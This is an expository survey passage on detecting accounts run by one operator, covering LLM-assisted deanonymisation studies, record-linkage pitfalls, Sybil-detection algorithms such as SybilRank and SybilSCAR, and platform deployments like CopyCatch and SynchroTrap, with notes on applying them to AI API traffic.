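A model first summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner. The program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to another text's list when the two texts have similar meanings. It uses these embeddings to find the most similar candidates. A model then examines this shortlist and picks the best match or none. The program gives each match a confidence score and reports only the matches that score above a threshold.

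In one test, Lermen and colleagues used people whose profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. The program searched for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 forum accounts. At a threshold that gave 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%.

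Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn page are probably easier to find because they are not hiding. The program found a much smaller share of people when it had less information. In a test on Reddit, the researchers separated each person's posts in the main film community from their posts in smaller ones, and kept only the opinions about films. The program found 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

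Another test used partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which an AI asked 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues gave 33 of the interviews to an agent that could search the web. It named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct, though they had no certain way to check. The scientists were describing their own research at length, which reveals much more about a person than a programmer's question about why a web request fails.

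Most of these tests assumed that everyone had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if only one person in 10,000 did, and reported that the program would still find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. For that precision, the program could wrongly identify only about one in a million people without a match. The test included about 5,000 such people, far too few to establish so low an error rate. Even one wrong identification among them would have meant an error rate of 0.02% and reduced precision to about 4%, so the result depends on the program having made no such errors at that threshold.

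### Why similar people look like one person

Novak and colleagues report that their program mistakenly merged two users, ColdWater and ClaraBella, apparently because they wrote about the same topic. Both spent their time answering questions about how to use the message board.

Homophily, the tendency of connected people to be similar, serves as evidence in graph methods for finding fake accounts but produces false matches in alias resolution. Bhattacharya and Getoor give the example of two people called J. Doe who have the same age and address but may be brothers.

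Homophily also makes sums of match weights unreliable. Adding the weights is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that agreement on one does not make agreement on another more likely. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, points out that first names and surnames are often not independent. Two different people with the same first name are more likely than chance to have the same surname, because both kinds of name vary with ethnicity.

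Assuming that features are independent can greatly overstate the evidence that two accounts have one controller. Suppose that two accounts share an office network, keep the same hours and use the same technical vocabulary. Suppose also that accounts with one controller agree on each feature 80% of the time, and random pairs 1% of the time. If the features were independent, only one random pair in a million would agree on all three, and such agreement would be 512,000 times as likely under one controller as under two. But among different people in the same office, perhaps half of all pairs keep the same hours, and half of those also share a vocabulary. Pairs with different controllers then agree on all three about once in 400, and the ratio falls to about 205.

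A provider can reduce this error by estimating *u* from people who are alike for innocent reasons, such as colleagues or students on one course, instead of from random pairs. The same concern applies to language models. Lermen and colleagues argue that their false-alarm rate should carry over to other settings because a well-calibrated program should not be wrong more often there. But homophily may raise the rate, since ten engineers who ask about the same company's code probably resemble one another more than ten random Reddit users do.

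### Five billion pairs

Even without homophily, a search for every linked pair produces many false matches because almost all pairs are unlinked. A set of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs. If one operator controls 50 of the accounts and nobody else has more than one, only 1,225 pairs are linked. A test that finds 90% of linked pairs (its recall) and wrongly flags only 0.01% of unlinked pairs (its false-alarm rate) would return about 1,100 correct pairs and 500,000 false ones, so about one flagged pair in 450 would be correct.

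Calculating with match weights leads to the same answer. The starting weight is about −22 because true pairs are so rare, and a positive result adds only about 13. Reaching 90% precision at the same recall would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 40 million.

The task is far easier if the provider already knows one of the operator's accounts, called a seed. It can compare the seed with the other 99,999 accounts, 49 of which belong to the same operator. The same test finds about 44 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so roughly four in five flags are correct. Choosing candidate pairs also helps because it removes most unrelated pairs before the test. But the unrelated pairs that remain already have something in common, so the test will probably flag a larger share of them by mistake.

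Grouping can multiply false matches. Suppose a program has correctly put an operator's 50 accounts in one group and a company's 40 in another. If it then wrongly matches one account from each, the simple joining rule merges the two groups, and 2,000 pairs (50 times 40) falsely appear to share a controller. The 500,000 false pairs in the larger example average ten false links per account. If they fell at random, the rule would put almost all 100,000 accounts into a single group.

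Novak and colleagues use a stricter rule. Before merging two groups, their program averages how highly all the members rank one another as possible authors, so one strong resemblance is not enough to join two large groups whose other members are unalike. The program stops when no remaining merger has a good enough average. The rule limits the damage from a single false match, but also makes it harder to recognise an operator whose accounts do very different work.

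### What carries over to API traffic

None of these experiments used ordinary API traffic, and several of the features they relied on depend on a person typing. Writing style would probably lose the most value as evidence in API traffic, where software often fills in a template thousands of times or sends text written by another model. Any characteristic phrases then come from the template or the model, and misspellings may disappear. Two unrelated customers who install the same open-source agent may send nearly identical instructions. Collecting more requests does not help, because a thousand copies of a template contain no more information about its author than one copy. A template is much better evidence if only one customer uses it, which may have been true of Alibaba's fixed prompt.

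Hours of activity remain useful when a person starts each request, for example during a coding session. But an automated queue may run all night, and a public app's traffic follows its users' hours, not those of the developer who holds the account. A relay mixes many customers' hours in one account.

API records have no close equivalent of display names or shared contacts, so collective resolution would have to rely on details such as payment cards and servers.

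The subject of the requests may be the hardest feature for an operator to change, because rewording a prompt is easier than changing the project behind it. Lermen and colleagues' program relied mainly on what people wrote about. If requests from two accounts concern the same unpublished code, a common template does not explain the resemblance. But an operator who divides a project into routine pieces leaves fewer such details in each account, and colleagues on a legitimate project also ask about the same code.

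## The theory of finding fake accounts from a social graph

Alias resolution links accounts that resemble each other, but an operator can make their accounts look different. Methods for finding Sybil accounts on social networks instead use an account's connections to real people, which are harder to fake. These methods score each account by how likely it is to be fake, but they don't show whether two fake accounts have the same operator.

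### Why one party can present many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the problem and proved why it is difficult. It studied peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or share work without a central server. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five computers in case one is hostile, but this is useless if a single hostile computer poses as all five.

A computer in such a system receives messages but cannot observe the machines that send them. If no authority confirms that each identity belongs to a different party, the computer can only test the identities by giving each one a task that one party could not do for two identities at once. Douceur describes tests of communication, storage and computing power. In the computing test, each identity receives a different puzzle that takes many guesses to solve but only one calculation to check.

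These tests limit an attacker to a number of identities proportional to its resources. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 100 times that computer's power can pass as 100 identities. The tests must also all happen at once, or the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass any number of them one after another. Sign-up checks have the same weakness if an operator can reuse one phone number for many accounts.

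Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't keep out fakes. If a newcomer needs 50 vouchers, 50 colluding attackers can vouch for as many fakes as they like. Even one weak attacker can get 20 identities accepted if there are 1,000 honest computers and they run their checks at different times. The attacker divides the computers into 20 groups of 50 and shows each group a different identity, so each identity gets 50 vouchers.

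An AI provider is a central authority, so Douceur's proof does not rule out the provider telling its customers apart. But an authority helps only to the extent that it checks who people are. Douceur warns about systems that rely on a central authority without acknowledging it, for example by treating each IP address as a separate party. Residential proxies, which Alibaba's accounts used, undermine IP-based checks.

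### Friendship as a scarce resource

Yu and colleagues (2008) saw only limited progress on defences that work without a central authority, and in *SybilGuard* they turned to social networks. An operator can create any number of accounts and make them all friends with one another, but a friendship with an honest person requires that person's consent.

In a social graph, each account is a point (a node) and each friendship is a line between two points (an edge). The honest accounts form one region and the Sybils another, and the edges between the two regions are called attack edges. If there are few attack edges, they form a bottleneck between the regions, no matter how many Sybils there are.

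The methods look for this bottleneck with random walks. A walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a random friend of the current account. After enough steps, the chance of being at an account depends only on how many friends it has, not on where the walk started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. A network is fast mixing if this time grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts, *n*. For a million accounts, log₂ *n* is about 20. A walk of that length from an honest account can reach almost anywhere in a fast-mixing honest region, but it seldom crosses an attack edge.

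The methods therefore work only if there are few attack edges, the honest region mixes fast, and the defender has at least one seed known to be honest.

In *SoK*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) explained why mixing is a better basis for detection than other features. They imagined an operator who builds an exact copy of the honest region without a single attack edge. The copy has the same distribution of friend counts as the original, so friend counts cannot be used to tell the two apart. The bottleneck is harder to hide. They measured it by conductance, which for a group of accounts is the number of edges leaving the group divided by its members' total number of friendships. The conductance of a whole network is the lowest value for any group with no more than half of the friendships.

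They tested this on part of Facebook with 63,392 accounts, to which they added as many Sybils. With 8,119 attack edges, conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, a clear sign of a bottleneck. With 81,434 attack edges, or about 1.3 per Sybil, it was back at 0.020. An operator whose fake accounts each make one or two honest friends may therefore have too many attack edges for these methods to work.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

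SybilGuard compares a random walk from the seed with one from the suspect account, and accepts the suspect if the walks cross. Its successor, SybilLimit, runs many short walks from each account and records only the last edge of each. It accepts the suspect if the two sets of last edges overlap, but limits how many suspects any one edge can admit.

The number of walks comes from the birthday paradox, the surprisingly high chance that two people in a small group share a birthday. In a network with *m* edges, each account takes about √*m* walks. If each walk is equally likely to end on any edge, the chance that an account's walks and the seed's walks share at least one last edge is 1 − (1 − 1/√*m*)^√*m*, or about 63%, and more walks raise it. A Sybil's walks mostly end inside the Sybil region, where the seed's walks rarely go.

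*Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2018) compares the guarantees of SybilGuard and SybilLimit. In a network of *n* accounts, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √*n* log *n* Sybils per attack edge, and SybilLimit accepts on the order of log *n*. For a million accounts, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20,000 Sybils per attack edge for SybilGuard and 20 for SybilLimit. The guarantees hold only if the number of attack edges is well below √*n* / log *n* for SybilGuard (about 50 in this network) and *n* / log *n* for SybilLimit (about 50,000).

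These limits depend on the number of attack edges, so an operator gains nothing by creating another thousand Sybils, but each new friendship with an honest user may let in 20 more Sybils. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) points out that Sybils can evade such defences by soliciting many friendships, and proposes also using negative feedback from users.

SybilLimit also disadvantages honest people with few friends. To make the network mix faster, it first removes every account with fewer than five friends, repeating this until all remaining accounts have at least five. Alvisi and colleagues found that this removed about 86% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors, in effect treating all of those editors as Sybils.

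### SybilRank

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed a faster method, SybilRank. Instead of simulating walks one by one, it calculates the probability that a short walk from a seed ends at each account. Cao and colleagues call this probability the account's trust. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide a fixed amount of trust equally among the seeds, and give every other account none.
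2. In each round, split each account's trust equally among its friends.
3. Stop after about log *n* rounds.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of friends, and rank the accounts by the result.

If *T*ᵢ(*v*) is the trust of account *v* after round *i*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends of account *u*, each round computes

*T*ᵢ(*v*) = sum of *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*) over all friends *u* of *v*.

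Stopping early is important because, after enough rounds, trust leaks through the attack edges until every account has the same amount per friend and the ranking contains no information. The division in step 4 corrects for popularity, because an account with many friends collects more trust whether or not it is honest.

Suppose there are six honest accounts, A to F. They are all friends with one another except for three pairs: A and F, B and E, and C and D. Four Sybils, W to Z, are all friends with one another. F has accepted a friend request from W, which creates the only attack edge. The defender knows that A is honest and gives it 1,000 units of trust. For ten accounts, log₂ *n* is about 3.3, so four rounds are enough.

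In round one, A divides its trust equally among its four friends, so B, C, D and E get 250 units each. After round two, A and F have 250 units each, and B to E have 125 each. F has five friends, so in round three a fifth of its trust, 50 units, crosses the attack edge to W. After round four, the Sybils have a total of 62.5 units. If the rounds continued until the amounts stopped changing, the Sybils would have about 342 units.

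The table shows each account's trust per friend after four rounds, first for this network and then for versions with more attack edges.

| Account | One attack edge (F–W) | Four: F with every Sybil | Four: F–W, and A with X, Y and Z | Five: F–W, and A with every Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the seed) | 43.8 | 39.1 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| B, C, D and E (each) | 35.9 | 31.3 | 21.9 | 20.1 |
| F | 37.5 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
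| W | 6.3 | 9.8 | 23.3 | 20.9 |
| X, Y and Z (each) | 4.2 | 9.8 | 21.9 | 22.5 |

With one attack edge, every honest account ranks far above every Sybil. If F befriends all four Sybils, the gap narrows but the order is still correct. If X, Y and Z befriend the seed instead, W ranks above four honest accounts and the other three Sybils tie with those four. Adding another attack edge, between A and W, puts all four Sybils above B, C, D and E, so a platform that banned the four lowest-ranked accounts would ban only honest people.

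Cao and colleagues prove that, in a fast-mixing network of *n* accounts with *g* randomly placed attack edges, the number of Sybils that outrank honest accounts is at most on the order of *g* log *n*. The failure in the table doesn't contradict this, because the Sybils chose to befriend the seed instead of connecting at random. The limit also means little in a network of ten accounts, where it would allow about three Sybils per attack edge to outrank honest accounts.

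SybilRank performs poorly when there are many attack edges, even if they are placed randomly. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues connected 5,000 Sybils to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three Sybils, SybilRank's AUC was only about 0.70.

SybilRank can use many seeds without extra computation, which limits the damage from one mistaken seed. Cao and colleagues recommend first dividing the network into communities, then checking a few accounts in each by hand and using the honest ones as seeds. Without this step, honest people in a community far from any seed might receive little trust. Cao and colleagues intended the ranking to guide human reviewers rather than trigger automatic bans.

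### Using known Sybils as well

SybilRank starts only from known honest accounts, although a platform usually knows some Sybils too. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) uses both known honest accounts and known Sybils. Its model considers every way of labelling the accounts as honest or Sybil, and treats labellings with fewer attack edges as more probable. For each edge, it multiplies a labelling's probability by *w* if the two accounts have the same label and by 1 − *w* if they don't. With *w* = 0.9, each additional attack edge divides a labelling's probability by nine.

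SybilBelief takes the labels the platform already knows as given and estimates the probability that each remaining account is honest. Even 100 unknown accounts can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, which is too many to check. It therefore uses an approximation called loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each account's estimate from its neighbours' estimates. If the network has loops, as when three people are all friends with one another, the estimates may never settle.

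Wang and colleagues designed SybilSCAR to avoid this problem. Each account has a starting probability *q* of being a Sybil: 0.6 for known Sybils, 0.4 for known honest accounts and 0.5 for the rest. In each round, SybilSCAR calculates a new probability *p* for every account *u* from its friends *v*:

*p*ᵤ − 0.5 = (*q*ᵤ − 0.5) + 2 × sum of (*p*ᵥ − 0.5)(*w* − 0.5) over all friends *v* of *u*

Here *w* is the probability that two friends have the same label. Suppose that *w* is 0.9 and that an unknown account has three friends known to be Sybils and one known to be honest. Each Sybil adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the honest friend subtracts 0.08, so the account's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.66 after one round. Wang and colleagues used much smaller values of *w*, between 0.51 and 0.54, because large values can prevent the calculation from converging when accounts have many friends.

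A simplified version of SybilSCAR has a proven limit on the order of *g* log *n* / *d*, where *d* is the average number of friends per Sybil. The guarantee is therefore stronger against tightly connected fakes than against fakes with few links to one another.

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods on a network of 41.7 million Twitter accounts, treating suspended accounts as Sybils. Of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked as most suspicious, 95.8% had been suspended. The figure was 77.5% for SybilBelief and 0.33% for SybilRank. Since about 0.5% of all the accounts had been suspended, SybilRank did worse than random selection. The Sybils had about 182 attack edges each, which violates SybilRank's main assumption.

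SybilSCAR's result depended on using equal numbers of honest accounts and Sybils as the known accounts. When the researchers used a random sample instead, which contained far more honest accounts, every method ranked accounts worse overall than random guessing would. Suspension is also an imperfect label, because Twitter may suspend real people and miss fakes.

More recent methods learn how much weight to give each neighbour instead of using a fixed rule. In *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, Heeb, Plesner and Wattenhofer (2024) trained a neural network to do this and report that it outperformed older algorithms when there were many attack edges. Most of their tests used artificial Sybil regions, which is common in this field because few labelled networks are available.

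### Testing a graph for homophily

All these algorithms rely on homophily, meaning that linked accounts tend to have the same label, real or fake. Gong and colleagues cite the Spanish network Tuenti as a case where this holds and the Chinese network RenRen as one where it doesn't. A platform with some labelled accounts can test its own graph for homophily before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues measure homophily as the share of edges that are not attack edges, but this can mislead when Sybils are rare. In their Twitter network, about 3% of edges were attack edges, so homophily was 97% by this measure. Yet they describe the homophily as very weak, because each Sybil had so many honest neighbours.

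The assortativity coefficient, a standard measure in network science, allows for the rarity of Sybils. It compares the observed share of edges that join accounts with the same label to the share that chance would produce:

*r* = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Suppose that 75% of edges join two honest accounts, 15% join two Sybils and 10% are attack edges. The observed share of edges that join accounts of the same type is 0.90. Honest accounts have 80% of the edge ends, with 75% from edges between themselves and 5% from attack edges. Sybils have the other 20%. If the ends were paired at random, the expected share would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The coefficient is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

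A coefficient of 1 means that there are no attack edges, and 0 means that connected accounts share a label no more often than they would by chance. The coefficient can be near 0 even when almost all edges join accounts with the same label. If 97% of edges joined two honest accounts and the other 3% were attack edges, it would be about −0.02.

A small sample can produce a high coefficient by chance. To check, an analyst can keep the edges as they are, shuffle the labels among the accounts and recalculate the coefficient, perhaps a thousand times. If almost none of the shuffled values is as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the ten-account example with one attack edge, the coefficient is 0.88. There are 210 ways to label four of the ten accounts as Sybils, and only the correct one gives a value that high.

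The labels must come from evidence other than the graph. If investigators found their known Sybils by following edges from accounts they had already caught, linked accounts will share labels because of how the investigators searched.

The coefficient also doesn't depend on where the attack edges are. Both versions of the example with four attack edges have a coefficient of 0.61, but SybilRank orders the accounts correctly in one and fails in the other. A high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the ranking will work, though a low one is a good reason not to use a graph.

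### Communities and the local guarantee

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other early methods work in much the same way. They ran the four methods on an artificial network made up of two communities of 256 accounts each, with few links between them. The methods ordered individual accounts differently, but all ranked the seed's community first. The network had no Sybils, so the accounts in the lower half of each ranking were honest members of the other community.

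Viswanath and colleagues concluded that the methods detect communities. A group of honest people with few outside friends can therefore look the same as a group of Sybils. In another experiment, they attached 256 Sybils to a network through 40 attack edges and gradually made its two honest communities more separate. Accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy also tended to be lower where the division into communities was stronger (a correlation of −0.81).

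They also let the Sybils choose honest friends close to the seed. On a Facebook network of graduate students at Rice University, the AUC then fell below 0.5, so the methods tended to rank Sybils as more trustworthy than honest students.

If Sybil detection amounts to community detection, an ordinary community-detection algorithm might be enough. Viswanath and colleagues tried one and found that it performed about as well as the specialised methods. Alvisi and colleagues accept the connection but warn that the choice of algorithm matters. The same algorithm had done well in tests where nobody was trying to exploit it, but they constructed an attack in which two attack edges can make it accept every Sybil, however many there are.

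Alvisi and colleagues propose giving each honest seed a white-list of trustworthy accounts from its own community, rather than trying to classify the whole network. Their method ranks accounts by how often a random walk visits them, divided by their number of friends. At each step, the walk returns to the seed with probability α and otherwise moves to a random friend of the current account.

They prove that this works for a community of *s* honest accounts with mixing time τ if far fewer than *s* / τ edges leave the community. With α set to 1/(10τ), the first *s* places in the ranking consist almost entirely of members of the community, for most choices of seed. The proof also assumes that a few people have very many friends and most have few, as is typical of social networks. For a community of 1,000 with a mixing time of 10, α is 0.01, and far fewer than 100 edges can connect the community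 to accounts outside it, honest or not.

Cao and colleagues rejected walks that return to the seed because they give too much trust to Sybils near the seed. Alvisi and colleagues prefer these walks because they find a sharper boundary around the community and the amount of computation depends on the size of the white-list rather than the whole network. The ten-account example suggests that avoiding returns offers little protection, since Sybils near the seed also defeat SybilRank.

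The local guarantee is more realistic because it doesn't require the whole honest region to mix fast. But it is less useful to a platform that wants to ban fakes, since an account missing from the white-list may belong to another honest community. For example, a company whose forty accounts are linked only to one another would be missing from an outsider's white-list, as would a group of forty Sybils. A platform could use the list to spare trusted accounts from extra checks, but would need other evidence to act against the rest.

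## What happened when social platforms used these methods

Few platforms have published results from running these methods on their own users. The best-documented early cases, from Spain and China, had opposite results, apparently because fake accounts befriended far more real people on the Chinese network.

### Tuenti

Tuenti was Spain's largest social network and was invitation-only. Its 14 reviewers inspected accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank, which ranks accounts by the trust that reaches them from known honest ones. They ran it on Tuenti's complete friendship graph from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships.

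They first adjusted the graph to suit the method. They cut friendships of accounts with extremely many friends (some of these accounts were well-maintained fakes) and set aside the newest users, who still had few friends. They then inspected four accounts in each of 595 communities and used the real ones as seeds.

The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. Reviewers also checked 100 random accounts in each block of 50,000. All those in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share fell to about 50% and then 10%. Cao and colleagues estimated that reviewers would need 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes using the ranking, and 10,300 hours using complaints.

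The samples were small. Even if all 100 sampled accounts are fake, up to about 3% of the block could be real, which would be 1,500 people in a block of 50,000. That is acceptable if a person reviews each account, but not if the platform bans the accounts automatically.

Tuenti's invitation rule helped detection because every fake started with a link to its inviter, often another fake. Among the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 80% had at most ten friends. Cao and colleagues also found that random walks from these fakes took much longer to spread through a community than walks from ordinary users, as the theory predicts. But they tested only fakes that SybilRank had already caught, which would favour that result.

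### RenRen

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts banned by RenRen, then China's largest social network, which had 120 million users and was open to anyone. Most of the fakes had no friendships with other fakes (the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and 80% in another). The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with real users, or about 155 attack edges per fake. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, SybilRank already struggled with fewer than one attack edge for every three fakes.

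Friendships between fake accounts seemed accidental. An operator who wanted to connect fakes would probably do so before approaching real users. Yang and colleagues examined the order in which 1,000 fakes had gained their friends, and found the links to other fakes scattered almost at random in that order. Operators used commercial tools that sent friend requests to popular users, and successful fakes were popular. Since fakes accepted nearly every request, the tools sometimes connected two of them by chance. A friendship between two fakes was therefore weak evidence that they had the same operator.

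The way RenRen caught these accounts may make them look more scattered than they were. A detector built by Yang and colleagues caught about 100,000 of them, partly by looking for accounts whose friends were not friends with one another. Such a detector is likely to miss tight clusters of fakes. RenRen caught the other 560,000 with earlier methods, which the paper does not describe.

The detector also looked for accounts that sent many friend requests and had few accepted. Users accepted 26% of requests from fakes, compared with 79% from real people. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real accounts, simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. At that false-alarm rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 600,000 people on a network of 120 million users. The live version adjusted its thresholds as it ran, but Yang and colleagues don't say how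 many of its bans were wrong.

Researchers disagree about why RenRen's graph fitted the theory so badly. Wang and colleagues say RenRen had not deployed even simple classifiers, which could have removed the most obvious fakes and left fewer attack edges. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' account that RenRen already had several detection methods. Cao and colleagues point out that SybilRank does not need fakes to befriend one another, only to have few friends among real users. On that view, the problem at RenRen was the 155 attack edges per fake, not the lack of clusters.

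### How slowly real networks mix

Graph methods also assume that a random walk soon reaches every part of the honest network. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, tested this on networks including Facebook, YouTube and LiveJournal. From each network's links they calculated μ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when a walk takes longer to lose the influence of its starting point. (In mathematical terms, it is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute value, of the matrix of step probabilities.) It gives a minimum mixing time:

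mixing time ≥ μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1 / (2ε))

Here ε is how far the walk's probabilities may still be from their long-run values. For YouTube, with 1.1 million accounts, μ was 0.997972, so the mixing time for ε = 0.1 is at least 396 steps. In theory, a network of that size should need about 20 steps, and tests of SybilLimit had used 10 to 15. LiveJournal needed roughly 1,500 to 2,500 steps.

These are worst-case figures, since the definition uses the slowest starting point. Walks from most accounts mixed faster, though usually not within 15 steps. Mixing tended to be slowest in networks whose links require personal acquaintance, such as physicists who have written papers together. This is a problem for graph methods, because those links would be the hardest for a fake account to get.

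Longer walks would reach more isolated honest people, but would also cross more attack edges. Placing seeds in every community, as at Tuenti, avoids part of this problem because each walk only has to cover its own community.

### From friendships to shared actions

Friendships with real users also became easy for fake accounts to get. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a market price of $26 or less for connecting fake accounts to 1,000 users. According to *SybilFrame* (2015), some Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, and others follow back out of courtesy.

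Boshmaf and colleagues tested SybilRank again at Tuenti in February 2014, and only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2011 result because the new graph included only people who had used the site that day. Tuenti had also adopted SybilRank in the meantime. If it had been banning the fakes that SybilRank ranked lowest, the remaining fakes would tend to be those that the method failed to rank low.

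Their own method, Íntegro, first predicts which real users are likely to accept a fake's friend request, using details such as how many friends they have and when they joined. An operator can't change these details by redesigning its fake profiles. Íntegro then gives those users' friendships less weight, so less trust passes to the fakes. The predictions were only moderately good, with an AUC of 0.76, but 95% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake.

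Other researchers studied actions instead of friendships. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) examined whom new Facebook users sent friend requests to and how those people responded. Its method reached an AUC above 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests, but it still classifies accounts one at a time. To find accounts that work together, researchers looked for shared targets, since an operator's accounts must all eventually interact with the page they are used to promote.

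### CopyCatch

A business or other organisation's Facebook Page looks popular when it has many Likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to find groups of accounts giving dishonest Likes. The program searches for at least *n* accounts that have liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within one time window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart. An account may miss some of the Pages if it matches a set share of them.

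The search works as follows:

1. Start from a Like chosen at random and build a small set of Pages around it.
2. Keep the Pages fixed, and move each Page's time window to cover more of the group's Likes.
3. Keep the windows fixed, and replace a Page if another one covers the same accounts and more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither improves the result.

Facebook ran an approximate version of this from many starting points at once, on as many as 10.4 billion Likes.

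Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with *n* = 20 accounts, *m* = 5 Pages and a window of one week (Facebook's real settings are secret). Suppose an operator uses all of its 1,000 accounts on each new Page for as long as it can. It can do this for four Pages, but from the fifth onward, no more than 19 of the accounts can like a Page in the same week without being caught. Another strategy might work better, but finding the best one involves a graph theory problem that had been open since 1951.

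Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that all of them involved deceit. With so small a sample, the true share of mistaken clusters could still be as high as about 13%. Only five of the clusters came from fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four came from malware, stolen passwords and social engineering (tricking people into acting). So in most clusters, the accounts belonged to real people but someone else controlled the Likes. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, which is more suitable than a ban when the account's owner is a victim.

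### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch relies on the fact that a person can like a Page only once. Facebook also wanted to detect actions that people repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which handles both one-time and repeated actions.

SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object can be something the operator has in limited supply, such as an IP address, or something it is trying to promote, such as a Page. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and occur close together, for example within an hour. SynchroTrap then measures how much of the two accounts' activity matches, using Jaccard similarity:

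similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

If account A uploads ten photos from one address, account B uploads twelve from the same address, and eight of these match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57. SynchroTrap joins every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster, like the simple joining rule in record linkage. It then flags every account in the clusters that are large enough.

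In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security team checked random samples of the accounts to estimate precision.

| Action | Object compared | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a Page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
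| Uploading photos | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

These are some of the best results any platform has published, but even 99.0% precision would mean about 7,300 innocent accounts among the 730,000. Precision here is the share of those accounts that were malicious, including real accounts that someone had taken over. It doesn't measure how often two accounts in a cluster had the same operator.

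Cao and colleagues acknowledge that operators could spread actions over more time, addresses or targets. They prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object undetected, but it is too high to matter. It exceeds 10⁴⁹ accounts with their example values of one-hour windows over one week. Operators' limited machines and addresses and their customers' deadlines are more realistic constraints. An operator without a deadline could let its accounts take turns, which produces few matches.

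### Fraudar

Operators can also disguise their accounts by having them like or follow popular things, as ordinary users do. *FRAUDAR* (2016), by Hooi, Song and colleagues, addresses this camouflage without using timing. It looks for a group of accounts with unusually dense links to a group of targets.

A link to a target with *d* followers has a weight of 1 / log(*d* + 5), so following the same celebrity counts for less than following the same obscure account. A block's score is the total weight of the links inside it, divided by the number of accounts and targets it contains. If 100 fakes all follow the same 50 customers, who have no other followers, each of the 5,000 links has a weight of about 0.215, and the score is about 1,074 / 150, or 7.2. If each fake also follows 200 celebrities, the block's score stays the same, because those links lead outside it.

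Because checking every possible block would take too long, Fraudar starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes least to the score. It then returns the highest-scoring block it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this block scores at least half as high as the best possible block. Camouflage therefore can't hide a sufficiently dense block, but an operator who assigns each customer to a different small set of accounts doesn't create one.

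On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, Fraudar flagged more than 4,000 accounts. Posts from most of them showed that they used services that sell followers. This is evidence of fraud but not of a single operator, because such a service, like a relay, may have many unrelated customers. The test used a copy of Twitter's graph, not a live deployment, and its evidence is weaker than that from the account reviews at Facebook.

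### Networks of coordinated accounts

Researchers who study political influence campaigns use a similar approach on public posts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general procedure. The analyst chooses a type of behaviour and connects each account to the items it shares, such as links or images. The analyst then joins accounts whose items are unusually similar, usually giving less weight to popular items, and discards the weak connections. The groups that remain connected are candidates for investigation.

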